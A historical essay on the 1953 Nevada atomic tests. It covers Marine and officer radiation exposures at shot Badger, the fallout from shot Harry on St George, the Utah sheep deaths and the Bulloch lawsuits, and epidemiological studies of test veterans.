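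Helicopters had meanwhile landed behind the trenches to collect a company of 200 men. Two helicopters carrying monitors went first, and the others waited for clearance. The first half of the company landed about two kilometres from ground zero at 5.25. The second battalion reached its objective on foot at about 6.05 and toured the wrecked equipment to within 1,000 yards of ground zero, and possibly closer. All the troops had left the forward area by 8.50 and were back in camp by 11.03.

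The fallout had a precedent, although the Marines' own report called it "unprecedented and unanticipated". At shot Nancy, 25 days earlier, the wind had also shifted and dropped fallout between the troops and their objective, according to *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE, 1953* (Ponton, Massie and colleagues, 1982). One of the two units there had to change direction to avoid it, and one encountered radiation of 14 R an hour. The Marines were new to Nevada, but the staff of Camp Desert Rock had been at Nancy and had good reason to expect that this might happen again.

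Pocket dosimeter readings averaged 4.8 R for the battalion that turned back and 2.3 R for the other. If 4.8 R is right for all 862 men, the risk estimate that the Advisory Committee adopted forty years later implies about three extra cancer deaths among them. Nobody could have worked out that number in 1953, but the men could have waited in the trenches until monitors had surveyed the ground, as the helicopters did. This obvious precaution would have made the exercise somewhat less realistic, because the Marines wanted to practise advancing quickly. The test organisation was more cautious with its own staff, and did not open the area to the teams recovering scientific instruments until 7.10, more than two and a half hours after the explosion.

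Even so, twelve people on the scientific side received more than 3.9 R that morning. Most of them were radiation monitors, and one monitor's badge showed 17.5 R. The test director let some vehicles use a road where fallout measured more than 50 R an hour. Some teams took this to mean they could ignore the usual limit elsewhere, and an unknown number received too much radiation as a result.

### The officer volunteers

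Twelve Army and Marine officers volunteered to watch Badger from a trench 2,000 yards from the tower, half as far away as the other troops. Each had used a military manual to calculate how close he could come while receiving no more than 5 R from the explosion itself and keeping the blast below eight pounds per square inch and the heat below one calorie per square centimetre.

One of the officers was leaning against the front wall, holding a radiation meter. He wrote afterwards that he was "blinded by absolute whiteness" for several seconds and felt the earth shift back and forth. When he could see again, the needle was past the top of the scale, 500 R an hour. Then the blast passed overhead and filled the air with dust. The reading stayed at 500 for 15 to 20 seconds, long enough to deliver nearly 3 R even if the true rate was no higher. The officers decided to leave, and about seven minutes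 later, with the level still at 30 to 50 R an hour, they set off for a road 200 yards away, where it was down to 1 R an hour. A truck took them to the main trenches, where psychologists interviewed them, and then to a decontamination station.

Each man wore at least ten film badges, but even these careful measurements were uncertain. One set of readings ranged from 5.2 to 9.5 R, and another, probably less accurate, from 6.8 to 14.9 R. None of the badges recorded neutrons, which hardly reached the troops at 4,000 yards but did reach the men at 2,000. Massie and colleagues give a later reconstruction of about 7.2 R from gamma rays and 2.5 from neutrons, a total close to the limit of 10.

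Other volunteers received far more. A DOD memorandum cited by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments states that the 1953 volunteers' badges showed an average of 14 R of gamma radiation, but that the true dose, including neutrons, was probably 24 rem. These figures probably refer to the volunteers at Simon, the next shot in the series, where seven of the eight exceeded the limit; they cannot describe the men at Badger. The committee estimated that 24 rem carries about a one in fifty risk of fatal cancer. The AEC had accepted the 10 R limit on the understanding that "it is not intended that these exposures result in any injury".

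The Army continued to use volunteers. In April 1955 a press report, *13 Volunteers at Atom Test*, described twelve officers and a civilian instructor inspecting the trench where they were to sit less than a mile and a half from a 40-kiloton explosion. This was farther away than the officers at Badger had been, but the bomb was expected to have almost twice the yield.

### Film badges and the fear of claims

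Of the 17,062 participants in the 1953 series whom the DOD had identified by 1994, only 2,282 (about 13%) are known to have received a film badge. The Army's surgeon general had ruled that units need not report a one-time exposure, so exercise planners decided to issue one badge to each platoon of manoeuvre troops and one to each busload of observers. At Badger, the plan was to give every Marine a badge, but each platoon got two. Each company of perhaps 200 men got two pocket dosimeters.

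The readings from Badger show that one or two badges per platoon could not establish what the other men had received. Within the battalion that turned back, surviving badges range from less than 0.1 R to more than 7 R. Their average is 3.0 R, well below the 4.8 R from the pocket dosimeters. Because the Army did not know most men's doses, it could not enforce a limit of 6 R for each man over six months.

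Film badges were available. The test organisation's radiation unit issued about 1,600 in the week of the Badger test, and in 1951 the Army had planned to put one in every empty foxhole. Men without badges lacked evidence of their exposure that they would need if they fell ill. The missing badges did not themselves raise anyone's dose, because a badge has to be developed in a laboratory before it can be read and so cannot protect its wearer on the day.

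Officials had been thinking about that evidence since 1946, when the two Crossroads tests at Bikini contaminated the target ships and the sailors who boarded them. Stafford Warren, the medical director there, expected "difficult and expensive medico legal problems". General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was reportedly "very much afraid of claims" from men who had been at Bikini. In August 1947 he met with the head of the Veterans Administration and representatives of the Public Health Service and of the armed services' surgeons general. The meeting led to an advisory group, which its founders gave the vague name Central Advisory Committee because they did not want the public to know that the Veterans Administration might face claims over radiation. The group recommended publicising a programme on medical radioisotopes while keeping the proposed Atomic Medicine Division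 confidential.

The division apparently never operated, but some secret records were kept. In 1959 the agency's chief medical director recommended Dr George Lyon for an award and credited him with maintaining classified records that were "essential to proper evaluation of claims" by veterans of the wartime bomb project. The Advisory Committee looked for these records in the 1990s but could not identify them.

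In August 1952, the Army was proposing to stop keeping detailed records of its personnel's radiation exposures. A confidential letter that month explained that the requirement had originally been meant "to protect the government's interest" if large numbers of veterans sued over radiation in an atomic war. The records seem to have been kept more for the government's legal defense than for the men's medical care. Eight months later, the Marines went into the trenches at Badger with two radiation badges to a platoon.

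### Fear, instruction and consent

Psychologists studied the troops throughout the exercises. The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that later compiled the history of the tests, reported that psychologists tested men at shots Charlie, Fox and George in 1952 and at shot Galileo in 1957. The Human Resources Research Office, a contractor at George Washington University, did much of the work. One of its reports on Desert Rock V examined how far learning about atomic weapons changed the men's attitudes to them.

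The Army told the men little about what was coming until almost the last moment so that their reactions would be honest, according to The National Interest's *No Longer Classified*. Before one exercise, more than 80% said they were not worried, and almost as many said they would have volunteered. Men of higher rank and better education had the fewest concerns. These answers cast doubt on the Army's belief that its soldiers were unduly afraid of radiation. But the men may have answered this way only because they did not yet know what they would be doing, or did not want to admit fear to researchers working for the Army.

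Most of the men in the trenches were there under orders, so a soldier's statement that he would have volunteered is not evidence of consent, because he had no chance to refuse. The Advisory Committee counted six activities at the bomb tests that would now be considered research on human subjects. At the time, officials clearly treated only two of them that way. One was the work with the officer volunteers, and the other was a set of experiments on whether the flash temporarily blinded men. The six activities together involved at most 3,000 of the more than 200,000 people at the tests.

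The officer volunteers came closest to informed consent, since they had studied the weapon's effects and chosen their own distance. Ordinary troops got their information from lectures that the Army had designed to make them less afraid, which gave the lecturers little reason to dwell on cancer. An Air Force doctor, identified as Dr Sells, had raised the problem at a meeting in 1949. He asked how doctors should ethically treat effects that were possible but unknown, and remarked that they could "create more anxiety by being scientifically scrupulous". In 1950 a military participant dismissed cancer twenty years later as "of no significance to us", but that remark was about war. The Marines at Badger were on a training exercise and were back in camp before lunch.

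### How large the doses were

Most participants received low doses. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reports an average of about 0.6 rem among men with film badges at all American atmospheric tests, roughly what an average American now receives in a year from all sources. The committee thought these men were fairly representative of the rest. About 1,200 participants received more than 5 rem, averaging 8.1 rem. The committee found almost no acute radiation injury. Concern about cancer reached the public only later, with a group of leukaemias among men who had been at shot Smoky in 1957.

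The count of 1,200 may be too low. Major General Kenneth Hagemann, director of the Defense Nuclear Agency, told a congressional panel in January 1994 that about 1,600 men had received more than 5 R in the Desert Rock exercises alone, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both figures are a small share of the total, but neither can be exact because there were so few badges in the 1953 series. An average across all the tests also hides high exposures at individual shots such as Badger.

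The exercises had some military value too. An official account, *Military On-Site Training and Observation*, called them "of real value" for training troops and commanders in protecting themselves and in using atomic weapons. That is plausible for the first few exercises, when nobody had tried such an attack. It is less clear what the Army could still learn by sending large units towards tower shots after shot Nancy had shown how quickly fallout could reach them.

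A military body could refuse a drill it thought too dangerous. In 1952 the Navy also wanted more realistic training and considered spraying radioactive material on ships for its crews to deal with. Its Bureau of Medicine rejected the idea, writing that it "fully appreciates" the need for realism but that the material might get inside the men's bodies and create a hazard serious enough to outweigh the benefit. It allowed only the sealed sources already common in basic training. The comparison with Desert Rock is imperfect, because the Navy's drill would have put loose contamination directly on the ships where the men worked. Still, the Navy faced the same Soviet threat as the Army that year, and its doctors decided the training did not justify the risk of long-term injury.

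## Shot Harry and the fallout on Nevada and Utah

On 19 May 1953, a month after fallout from shot Badger drove a battalion of Marines back to their trenches, fallout from shot Harry came down on St George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people. According to *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023), no other test at the Nevada site exposed the population to as much fallout. Joseph Lyon, a University of Utah researcher who studied leukaemia in the region, estimated that about 80% of the exposure in the surrounding county came on the day of the shot and in the following week (Bauman, 1990, *'Dirty Harry' Put Radiation Needle Off the Dial*).

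### Warnings from earlier shots

Two shots earlier that spring had dropped heavy fallout outside the site. After Nancy, on 24 March, monitors asked the people of Lincoln Mine, Nevada, to stay indoors for two hours. Simon, on 25 April, yielded 43 kilotons, a fifth more than its designers had predicted, and contaminated two highways. Police helped set up roadblocks, where monitors checked nearly 400 vehicles and washed about 50 of them.

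In its first report, submitted in May 1953, the AEC committee studying the future of the site admitted that "good fortune" had helped to keep exposures in nearby towns within the permissible level, according to Fehner and Gosling. The report came too early to take account of that spring's shots. On 13 May John Bugher, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, told the commissioners that people in some thinly populated places might have received as much as 10 R from Simon, and that rain had brought down enough of the shot's fallout near Troy, New York, to give an exposure of 2 R.

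The commissioners let the series continue. On 18 May, the day before Harry, they approved an extra shot called Climax, which Los Alamos expected to yield 70 kilotons, far more than any earlier Nevada test. Los Alamos wanted it because unexpected yields from two earlier shots had raised doubts about the hydrogen-bomb tests planned for the Pacific in 1954, which would cost over $100 million.

### The morning of 19 May

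The test staff postponed Harry four times. They had planned it for 2 May, but fallout from Simon contaminated the firing area, so they moved it to 16 May. According to *Shots Encore to Climax* (Massie, Maag and colleagues, 1982), they then delayed it three times, a day at a time, because of the weather. On 19 May they judged the weather "perfectly satisfactory" and fired the 32-kiloton bomb from a 300-foot tower at 5.05 in the morning.

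The cloud rose to 42,500 feet. The wind came from the south-south-west at 18 knots at 10,000 feet, from the west at 38 knots at 20,000 feet, and from the west-north-west at 60 knots or more at 30,000 feet and above. A slight change in the wind moved the fallout farther north than the forecasters had expected. The fallout was heaviest along Highway 93 in Nevada and around St George.

Roadblocks went up again on the highways. Monitors asked people in Mesquite and Bunkerville, two Nevada towns near the Utah border, to stay indoors for 45 minutes. Shortly after nine, when the reading in St George was 0.3 R an hour, a monitor there named Frank Butrico told local officials that people should take cover. Residents stayed indoors for about two hours and were back on the streets by noon.

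Not everyone accepts this official timetable. Rice describes a delayed warning and allegations that the AEC falsified a report to misstate when the warning came and how well it worked. A false report would be serious evidence of deceit. The delay itself probably affected the gamma dose less than one might expect, because people received most of that dose over the following days and weeks.

### Exposures and the public limit

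In 1953 the AEC's limit for people living near the site was 3.9 R in thirteen weeks, the same as for the staff of the tests. The staff wore film badges and had taken the job. The public included infants and pregnant women, few of whom could have known that a limit existed. Fehner and Gosling give these readings and estimates for the spring of 1953:

| Shot | Place | Highest reading | Estimated exposure |
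|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy | Lincoln Mine, Nevada | 0.58 R an hour | At most 3.4 R |
| Simon | Highways 91 and 93 | 0.46 R an hour | Not given |
| Simon | Thinly populated areas | Not given | Up to 10 R |
| Harry | St George, Utah | 0.3 R an hour | Up to 6.0 R over a lifetime |

The figure for St George covers a lifetime, so it cannot be set directly against a limit for thirteen weeks. But a standard rule of thumb makes the conversion possible. The radiation from fresh fallout weakens roughly in proportion to t^(−1.2), where t is the time since the detonation. If fallout arrives at time a and gives a dose rate R, then

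total dose = 5 × R × a, and the share received by time T = 1 − (a/T)^0.2.

In St George, the fallout arrived about four hours after the detonation, and the dose rate was then 0.3 R an hour. This gives a total dose of 6.0 R, the same as the official estimate. A person who stayed outdoors the whole time would have received about 72% of that, or 4.3 R, within thirteen weeks, slightly more than the limit.

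Most people probably received less, because houses block part of the gamma radiation and rain and wind carry some of the fallout away. The instruments in St George had also picked up fallout, and a clean one gave a corrected reading of 0.22 R an hour, which lowers the thirteen-week figure to about 3.2 R. A later official estimate put the lifetime exposure at 2.5 R. The AEC could therefore argue that the town had stayed within the limit, but the margin was small and the limit covered the total from every shot in those thirteen weeks. Some of the people exposed to Simon may well have exceeded it.

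The order to stay indoors could do little against gamma rays. By the same formula, two hours inside would have saved about 7% of the lifetime dose, even if the walls had stopped all of them. Staying in did keep radioactive dust off people's skin and out of their lungs. None of these figures includes iodine-131 in milk, which was the greater danger to children's thyroids. Fehner and Gosling report later estimates that children who drank contaminated milk received thyroid doses ranging from inconsequential to possibly high enough to cause abnormalities.

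### What residents were told

Military planners had been thinking about public fear of radiation since 1948. A memorandum in IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books* called for "reeducation over a long period of time" to correct a "hysterical or alarmist complex." Admiral Parsons thought testing on remote islands made the fear worse, because it suggested that nowhere else was safe.

By 1953 the AEC was publicizing its tests. It invited about 250 journalists to Annie, the first shot of the series, and an estimated eight million people watched on television. Civil defence officials had built two wooden houses near the tower and filled them with furniture and mannequins, which a Las Vegas department store later displayed. People learned a lot about blast and fire this way, but much less about fallout, the danger they faced. The AEC's handbills and booklets for people near the site were reassuring.

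After Harry, the AEC announced that none of the fallout levels on the highway or in St George were "hazardous". Two days after the shot, a Cedar City newspaper set this assurance beside the order to stay indoors. *Atomic Fall Out* (1953) asked whether tourists would still come, and whether the radiation would "come and go" or accumulate in people's bodies. The AEC's assurance did not answer the second question. Some of the radiation did accumulate, in the thyroid and in bone.

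Butrico had been worrying about milk. He had to stay in St George for several more days because the residents were uneasy, and he considered taking samples from local dairies. Instead he bought a few samples in shops to avoid alarming anyone. The monitor thereby kept a specific concern from the people it affected. Buying from shops also made the test less useful, because families with a cow or goat did not get their milk there.

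Douglas Stringfellow, a Utah congressman, complained publicly to the AEC that his constituents were alarmed and bitter. AEC staff met him in Washington, and one of them took him to Nevada to watch a shot. Two weeks later he wrote that he had made speeches and broadcasts assuring people that the fallout could not harm them. Nobody knew enough about the effects of small doses of radiation to promise that.

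The AEC's defenders can point out that it did not hide the incident. National news agencies reported that people in southern Utah had been asked to stay indoors, the monitors acted quickly, and nobody showed signs of radiation sickness. Some senior officers thought the AEC's precautions were extreme and had caused needless worry. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reports that a House subcommittee concluded around 1980 that the government had lied about the dangers. For St George, the evidence is strongest on the AEC's assurances, which presented the exposures as harmless when the AEC did not know that they were.

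### Climax and the new rules

On 21 May, the commissioners questioned Bugher and the test director about the weather rules. The next day, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert said the AEC had a "serious psychological problem" and should consider alternatives to testing on the continent. He feared that one more incident could end testing there. He also pointed out that the AEC had asked President Eisenhower to approve Climax without telling him how large it was or what the dangers might be.

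Lewis Strauss, then Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, at first advised him not to approve Climax. Strauss changed his mind after Gordon Dean argued that cancelling the shot could delay the Pacific tests. Eisenhower approved it but complained, "I don't like to have the time element argued in such a case." He thought officials should have asked him three months earlier. In this case, the weapons programme's hurry did change a decision about risk, though the AEC's own late request caused part of the time pressure.

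The test staff then took great care over Climax. On 2 June they called off the drop with the bomber already in the air, because the forecast showed a growing chance of rain over Salt Lake City. They dropped the bomb two days later, and it burst 1,334 feet up. It yielded 61 kilotons, almost twice as much as Harry, but spread much less fallout outside the site. The AEC had known since Trinity that the height of a burst affected fallout more than its yield did.

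A review of the site then led to stricter rules. The committee proposed banning marginal shots and lowering the public's limit to 3.9 R a year, a quarter of the rate the old rule allowed. Under the height limits that AEC staff proposed in 1954, a 300-foot tower could carry at most 25 kilotons, so Harry would have needed a taller tower or a smaller bomb. The AEC accepted the committee's operating rules in June 1954.

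Monitoring also improved. By 1957 the AEC and the Public Health Service had divided the surrounding area into 17 zones, with a trained monitor living in each, and eight mobile teams could go wherever fallout landed. The monitors measured radiation and also had to get to know local families, give talks and show films, so the same people were responsible for warning the public and for keeping it calm.

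When fallout from shot Smoky reached St George in August 1957, the peak reading was about 0.012 R an hour, one twenty-fifth of the first reading after Harry. It is impossible to tell from one shot whether better rules or more favorable wind explains the difference. But the AEC had found ways to reduce the danger while still testing in Nevada, and most of them, such as using higher towers and waiting longer for suitable weather, had been available in 1953.

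### The sheep deaths

Ranchers from around Cedar City, Utah, wintered their sheep on the range north and east of the test site and drove them home in the spring of 1953 to be shorn and to lamb. Of 11,710 sheep in the area, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer. The brothers Kern and McRae Bulloch were among the owners. Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States* quotes Vera Bulloch, who wrote of the tests that "our lives had been changed forever".

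Utah officials told the AEC about the sheep deaths on 2 June, and veterinarians arrived within days. By then the carcasses were gone, so they could examine only surviving animals. They found sores on the sheep's faces and backs, and radioactivity in their organs. Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, wrote that the sores looked just like those on cattle burned by fallout from Trinity. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor" in the deaths.

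Drought and hunger may also have contributed to the sheep deaths, as it was the driest year in two decades and the sheep were underfed. Cattle had died too, but the AEC blamed malnutrition and refused to pay for them. It accepted that fallout had burned some horses and paid for twenty of them.

In June Bugher told the commissioners that the investigators did not think radiation had killed the sheep, but that it might have contributed. The AEC then ordered laboratory studies. At Hanford, its plutonium works in Washington State, scientists compared the thyroids of Utah sheep with those of sheep they had fed radioactive iodine, and found no sign of radiation damage in the Utah animals. Los Alamos researchers compared the Utah sheep's sores with burns they had produced on other sheep, but the results were less clear.

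Scientists discussed the findings at Los Alamos on 29 October. One doubted that the data threw "much light on the Utah situation". Gordon Dunning, an AEC health physicist, nevertheless persuaded nearly everyone present to sign a statement that the evidence suggested fallout had not caused the sores. In January 1954 the AEC announced it was "evident" that radioactivity had not caused the deaths. Two federal agencies agreed with the AEC's report. Utah's health department reviewed the report but did not endorse it, and the report mentioned no dissent.

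### The ranchers lose in court

The owners sued in February 1955 for $176,959. The government replied that testing was a matter of policy, and that the law did not allow suits over policy. In August, Judge A. Sherman Christensen let the case go ahead. He accepted that the court could not rule on the decision to test, but held that the government might still be liable for carelessness in carrying it out (*Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen, 1955).

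After the trial, Christensen (1956), in *Bulloch v. United States*, severely criticized the AEC for not warning the herders or even trying to find out where the sheep were. He accepted that nuclear testing was vital to the country but found no justification for negligently endangering lives or property. A telephone call or a visit to the herders was another easy precaution that the AEC had failed to take.

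But the ranchers also had to prove that fallout had harmed their sheep, and they failed. The government's experts testified that no sheep could have received a harmful dose. Two of the three veterinarians who had first suspected radiation seemed to have changed their minds. The herders and their dogs and horses had been in the same places as the sheep and showed no ill effects. Christensen ruled for the government, though he said in court that he was still not satisfied about the exact cause of the losses.

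### Fraud found and then rejected

Hearings in Congress in 1979 brought out papers that the ranchers had not seen, and they went back to the same judge. In August 1982 Christensen (1982), in a second *Bulloch v. United States*, set aside his own judgment. He found that the government had committed a fraud on the court in four main ways:

- **The lambs at Hanford.** By 1952 Leo Bustad and his colleagues had found that ewes fed radioactive iodine bore small, weak lambs, some of them dead, and gave too little milk. A government veterinarian had described the Utah lambs in almost the same terms. Bustad's comparison for the AEC left this out and mentioned the earlier work only in its references.
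- **The doses.** Government witnesses said that the sheep could not have received more than 5 R. Christensen thought that information in one of the AEC's own staff papers pointed to 30 to 100 R or more. The paper gave readings from the sheep's backs without saying that they came 26 days after exposure.
- **The veterinarians.** Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped the government's lawyers, sent Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing his opinion. Thompsett signed it with small changes. Trum also urged Veenstra to reconsider.
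- **The written answers.** The ranchers had asked whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with the AEC's report. The government answered that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed.

Christensen left the question of whether fallout had killed the sheep for a new trial. He thought the officials had wanted to protect the testing programme from interference because they believed the country needed it, and he found no conspiracy in high places or motive of personal gain. His view of their motive is about as close as the case comes to showing that the arms race led officials to mislead citizens, but his finding was later overturned.

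A three-judge panel overturned the ruling in 1983, and the full appeals court did so again in 1985, by five votes to two. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers already had all the important information in 1956. They had the veterinarians' first reports, they could question the witnesses, and they knew from the Hanford comparison where to find the details. The witnesses accused of helping to suppress evidence testified that nobody had suppressed any or pressured them. In any case, he wrote, fraud on the court requires corrupting the court itself, not just failing to disclose evidence to an opponent. He also counted the 25-year delay against the ranchers.

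Judge McKay, in dissent, replied that the question was whether the government had tried to hide the evidence, not whether more diligent ranchers could have found it. He added that Christensen, who had heard the witnesses at both trials, was in the best position to decide whom to believe. McKay also noted that dishonesty by a party's lawyers, who are officers of the court, counts as fraud on the court.

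The majority had a point about access, since Veenstra testified for the ranchers' view in 1956. Its finding that nothing showed the written answers to be misleading is harder to defend, because the ranchers asked whether anyone had disagreed and the government answered a different question. Veenstra had written to a government lawyer that months of new studies had not materially changed his position, but in the same letter he deferred to a large set of tissue samples he had only just heard about. One court read the letter as a scientist yielding to better evidence, and the other as a scientist yielding to pressure.

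The cause of the sheep deaths remains uncertain. The best evidence for the government is that the Utah ewes' thyroids looked normal, whereas the iodine that harmed lambs at Hanford also damaged the ewes' thyroids there. Hunger could also explain the losses, because starving ewes bear weak lambs and give little milk. Veenstra, however, argued that other radioactive substances might have done the damage, and that healthy laboratory sheep were a poor guide to hungry ones. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, later calculated that fallout was clearly a cause, but two other scientists disputed his assumptions. Seth noted that the losses began before Harry, although Nancy had already dropped fallout in the area in March, so the tests could still be responsible.

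The ranchers never got their new trial. In 1990 a House committee removed a payment for them from the fallout compensation bill. The bill's sponsor said Congress simply did not want to deal with the sheep, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990).

The Hanford work matters for the people of St George whatever killed the sheep, because it showed the AEC's biologists, a year before Harry, that radioactive iodine in a mother's food could harm her young. The laboratory doses were large and continued for months, so the results did not prove that milk in St George was dangerous, but they gave the AEC a reason to test it properly. Because iodine-131 decays so quickly, a month of tinned or powdered milk would have spared the town's children more than nine-tenths of their dose from iodine-131 in milk. In 1962 health authorities in Utah acted to reduce iodine in Salt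 Lake City's milk. In 1953 the recorded reason for not sampling the dairies was the fear of alarming people, which did not depend on rivalry with the Soviet Union.

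## What the tests did to the health of American soldiers and downwinders

Any harm that the tests did to soldiers and townspeople came mostly through cancers that appeared years later. Researchers have compared deaths among exposed and unexposed people and found some excesses, mainly of leukaemia, that are hard to tie to radiation. They have also estimated from the radiation doses how many cancers to expect, and these estimates imply deaths that the comparisons could never detect.

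### The leukaemias at shot Smoky

In 1976 a veteran said that his leukaemia came from Smoky, a 44-kiloton bomb that the AEC had fired from a 700-foot tower in Nevada on 31 August 1957. The federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tried to trace everyone who had been there. Nobody had kept a list, so the researchers started with 3,153 men who had received film badges at the site around that date, and added 71 from other sources. In 1980 they reported nine leukaemias among these 3,224 men. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a later count raised the number to ten, compared with the 4.0 expected from national rates.

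A group with four expected cases will have ten or more by chance less than once in a hundred times. But that figure assumes that the CDC chose Smoky before knowing who was ill, when in fact it chose the test because a man with leukaemia had come forward. With about two hundred American atmospheric tests, a few groups of participants were bound to have unusually high numbers by luck. The researchers also found four of the cases among people who got in touch after the publicity, which sick people are more likely to do than healthy people.

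No other type of cancer was more common than expected, and the total was 112 cases against an expected 117.5. Radiation could still have caused the extra leukaemias, because leukaemia is more sensitive to radiation than most cancers and appears sooner. The low doses are a stronger reason to doubt this. Later estimates put the average dose to the bone marrow, where leukaemia starts, at about 0.3 rem for men at the 1957 tests. At the committee's rate of 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that would cause less than one extra cancer death of any kind among 3,224 men. For radiation to explain six extra leukaemias, the men who fell ill must have received far more than their records suggest. That is possible, since doses at shot Badger varied widely within a single battalion, but nobody has shown that it happened at Smoky.

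*Mortality among Military Participants at the 1957 PLUMBBOB Nuclear Weapons Test Series* (2016) covers deaths up to 2010 among 12,219 men who took part in that year's tests, including 3,020 at the Smoky shot. Leukaemia had killed 27 of the Smoky men, 1.89 times the number expected from national rates. This count excludes chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, as is usual, because radiation has little or no known effect on it. Among the men who attended only other 1957 shots, the ratio was 0.87. The researchers reconstructed each man's radiation dose and found that leukaemia was no more common among those with higher doses.

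The Smoky men also died more often than expected from lung and other respiratory cancers, kidney disease and accidents. Fallout would not explain the accidents, so these men probably differed from the general population in some other way. Most were enlisted men, who smoked heavily, and smoking can cause leukaemia. The researchers could not explain the excess and suggested tobacco, chance or bias in the study. The leukaemias at Smoky are well documented, but the evidence that radiation caused them is weak.

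### The National Academy studies

The CDC's first report led the National Academy of Sciences to study many more veterans. Its *Studies of participants in nuclear tests* (1985) traced 46,186 men from five test series and compared the causes of 5,113 deaths with national rates. It confirmed the high number of leukaemia deaths among the men at Smoky, but found no excess in any of the five series as a whole.

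In 1989 the Defense Nuclear Agency told the Academy that the list of participants it had supplied was wrong. The list included 4,500 men who had never taken part and left out 15,000 who had. The Academy withdrew the results. Including men who were never exposed makes any effect of exposure look smaller. The missing men equaled a third of the number in the study, and leaving them out could have shifted the results either way.

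Poor records made such mistakes likely. The armed forces had not kept their test records for later health studies, and in 1973 a fire at the national personnel archive in St. Louis damaged the files of 17.5 million former soldiers. Gladeck and Johnson report that only 10 to 15% of the Army files from 1912 to 1959 could be recovered.

The National Academies then started again, and *The Five Series Study* (2000) compared 68,168 participants with 64,781 men of similar age, rank and service who had served in similar units but had not been at a test. This was a better comparison than national death rates because recruits have to pass a medical examination. Veterans therefore usually live longer than other men, and a group whose health had suffered could still look normal beside the general population.

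The researchers chose three main comparisons in advance and expressed each as a hazard ratio, which is the participants' risk of death divided by the other veterans' risk:

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| All causes | 1.00 |
| All cancers | 1.02 |
| Leukaemia, except the chronic lymphocytic type | 1.14 |

The leukaemia figure corresponds to about 25 extra deaths, but its margin of error runs from 0.90 to 1.44, so it could easily be due to chance. The National Academies estimated that a study would need four times as many men to establish a difference of that size.

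The researchers then analysed the two test sites separately, which they had not planned to do. The National Academies report that men who had been in Nevada were 1.49 times as likely to die of leukaemia as their comparison group, a statistically significant difference, while the ratio for the Pacific was 0.92. The Nevada result is the study's strongest evidence for an effect of radiation, and it agrees with what the CDC found at Smoky. However, researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find a significant difference by chance, which weakens this evidence. They also found high rates of prostate and nasal cancer, which earlier research on radiation gave them little reason to expect.

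They could not check whether leukaemia rose with dose, because a committee of outside experts had judged the Pentagon's dose estimates unsuitable for this. But the figures that Gladeck and Johnson give for each series allow a rough check. The table compares the share of participants with doses above 1 rem with the leukaemia results from an appendix to the National Academies study. None of the leukaemia results for individual series is statistically significant.

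| Test series | Site | Participants above 1 rem | Leukaemia, compared with the other series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, 1951 | Pacific | 57% | Low |
| Upshot-Knothole, 1953 | Nevada | 57% | Among the three highest |
| Castle, 1954 | Pacific | 36% | Among the three highest |
| Redwing, 1956 | Pacific | 41%, possibly overstated | Not among the three highest |
| Plumbbob, 1957 | Nevada | 9% | Among the three highest |

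If radiation were the main reason for the differences, participants in Greenhouse should have had a lot of leukaemia and those in Plumbbob, the series that included Smoky, very little. The timing does not fit radiation well either. Leukaemia from radiation usually appears within about a decade, but the participants' risk was lowest in the first five years and highest after fifteen. However, there were too few early deaths to conclude much from this.

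Deaths without a known cause may also have distorted the comparison. The researchers could not find the cause of 4.5% of the participants' deaths and more than 7% of the other veterans' deaths, so some leukaemia deaths in the comparison group may be missing from the count. This difference is small beside an increase of 49%, but the National Academies could not rule out a larger difference for particular diseases.

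### Other veterans and later follow-up

In other studies of veterans, the results depend heavily on the comparison group. Among 8,554 Navy men at Hardtack I, a Pacific test series in 1958, overall mortality was 10% higher than among similar sailors who had not been there. Cancers of the digestive organs caused 66 deaths, compared with 44.9 expected. The 1,094 men with doses above 1 rem had 42% more cancer deaths than expected. Radiation is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because a few rem should raise a man's risk of fatal cancer by only around 1% of its normal level. The researchers neither claimed that the risk was higher nor ruled it out, according to the National Academies' *Mortality of Veteran Participants in the CROSSROADS Nuclear Test* (1996).

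A study of British veterans found 28 cases of leukaemia and multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) among men who had been at tests, and six in the comparison group. The gap arose mostly because the comparison group's rates were far below the national rates, while the test veterans' rates were only slightly above them. Nobody has explained why the unexposed men had so few of these cancers.

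The largest American follow-up covers 114,270 men from eight test series, including Trinity, and runs to 2010, by which time 60% had died. The researchers had better dose estimates than the Academy, and put the average dose to the bone marrow at about 0.6 rem. Neither leukaemia nor any other cancer they tested became more common as dose increased. Asbestos and tobacco were probably more dangerous to most of these men than the bombs. Death rates from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, were unusually high, and many of the men had served on ships lined with asbestos. Smoking-related cancers were also high, which the researchers put down partly to the cigarettes in military rations.

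### About 106 expected deaths

This does not mean that the tests killed none of the soldiers. The Advisory Committee estimated the likely number of deaths from the men's doses. About 220,000 servicemen took part in at least one test, and the average film badge reading was 0.6 rem:

220,000 × 0.6 rem × 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem ≈ 106 deaths.

About 48,000 of the same men would be expected to die of cancer anyway. Chance alone would move that number by about 200 in either direction, so an extra 106 deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance. To detect an increase that small reliably, researchers would need more than ten times as many veterans and a comparison group that matched them almost perfectly. If the veterans smoked slightly more or less than the comparison group, the difference in lung cancer would be larger than the effect of the radiation.

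Studying only the men with the highest doses does not solve the problem. For the 1,200 or so veterans above 5 rem, the same calculation gives about eight extra deaths, on top of more than 250 cancer deaths expected anyway. Gladeck and Johnson count 39 men above 25 rem, most of them exposed to fallout from Bravo in the Pacific. Each man's risk was high enough to worry about, but 39 people are too few for a study.

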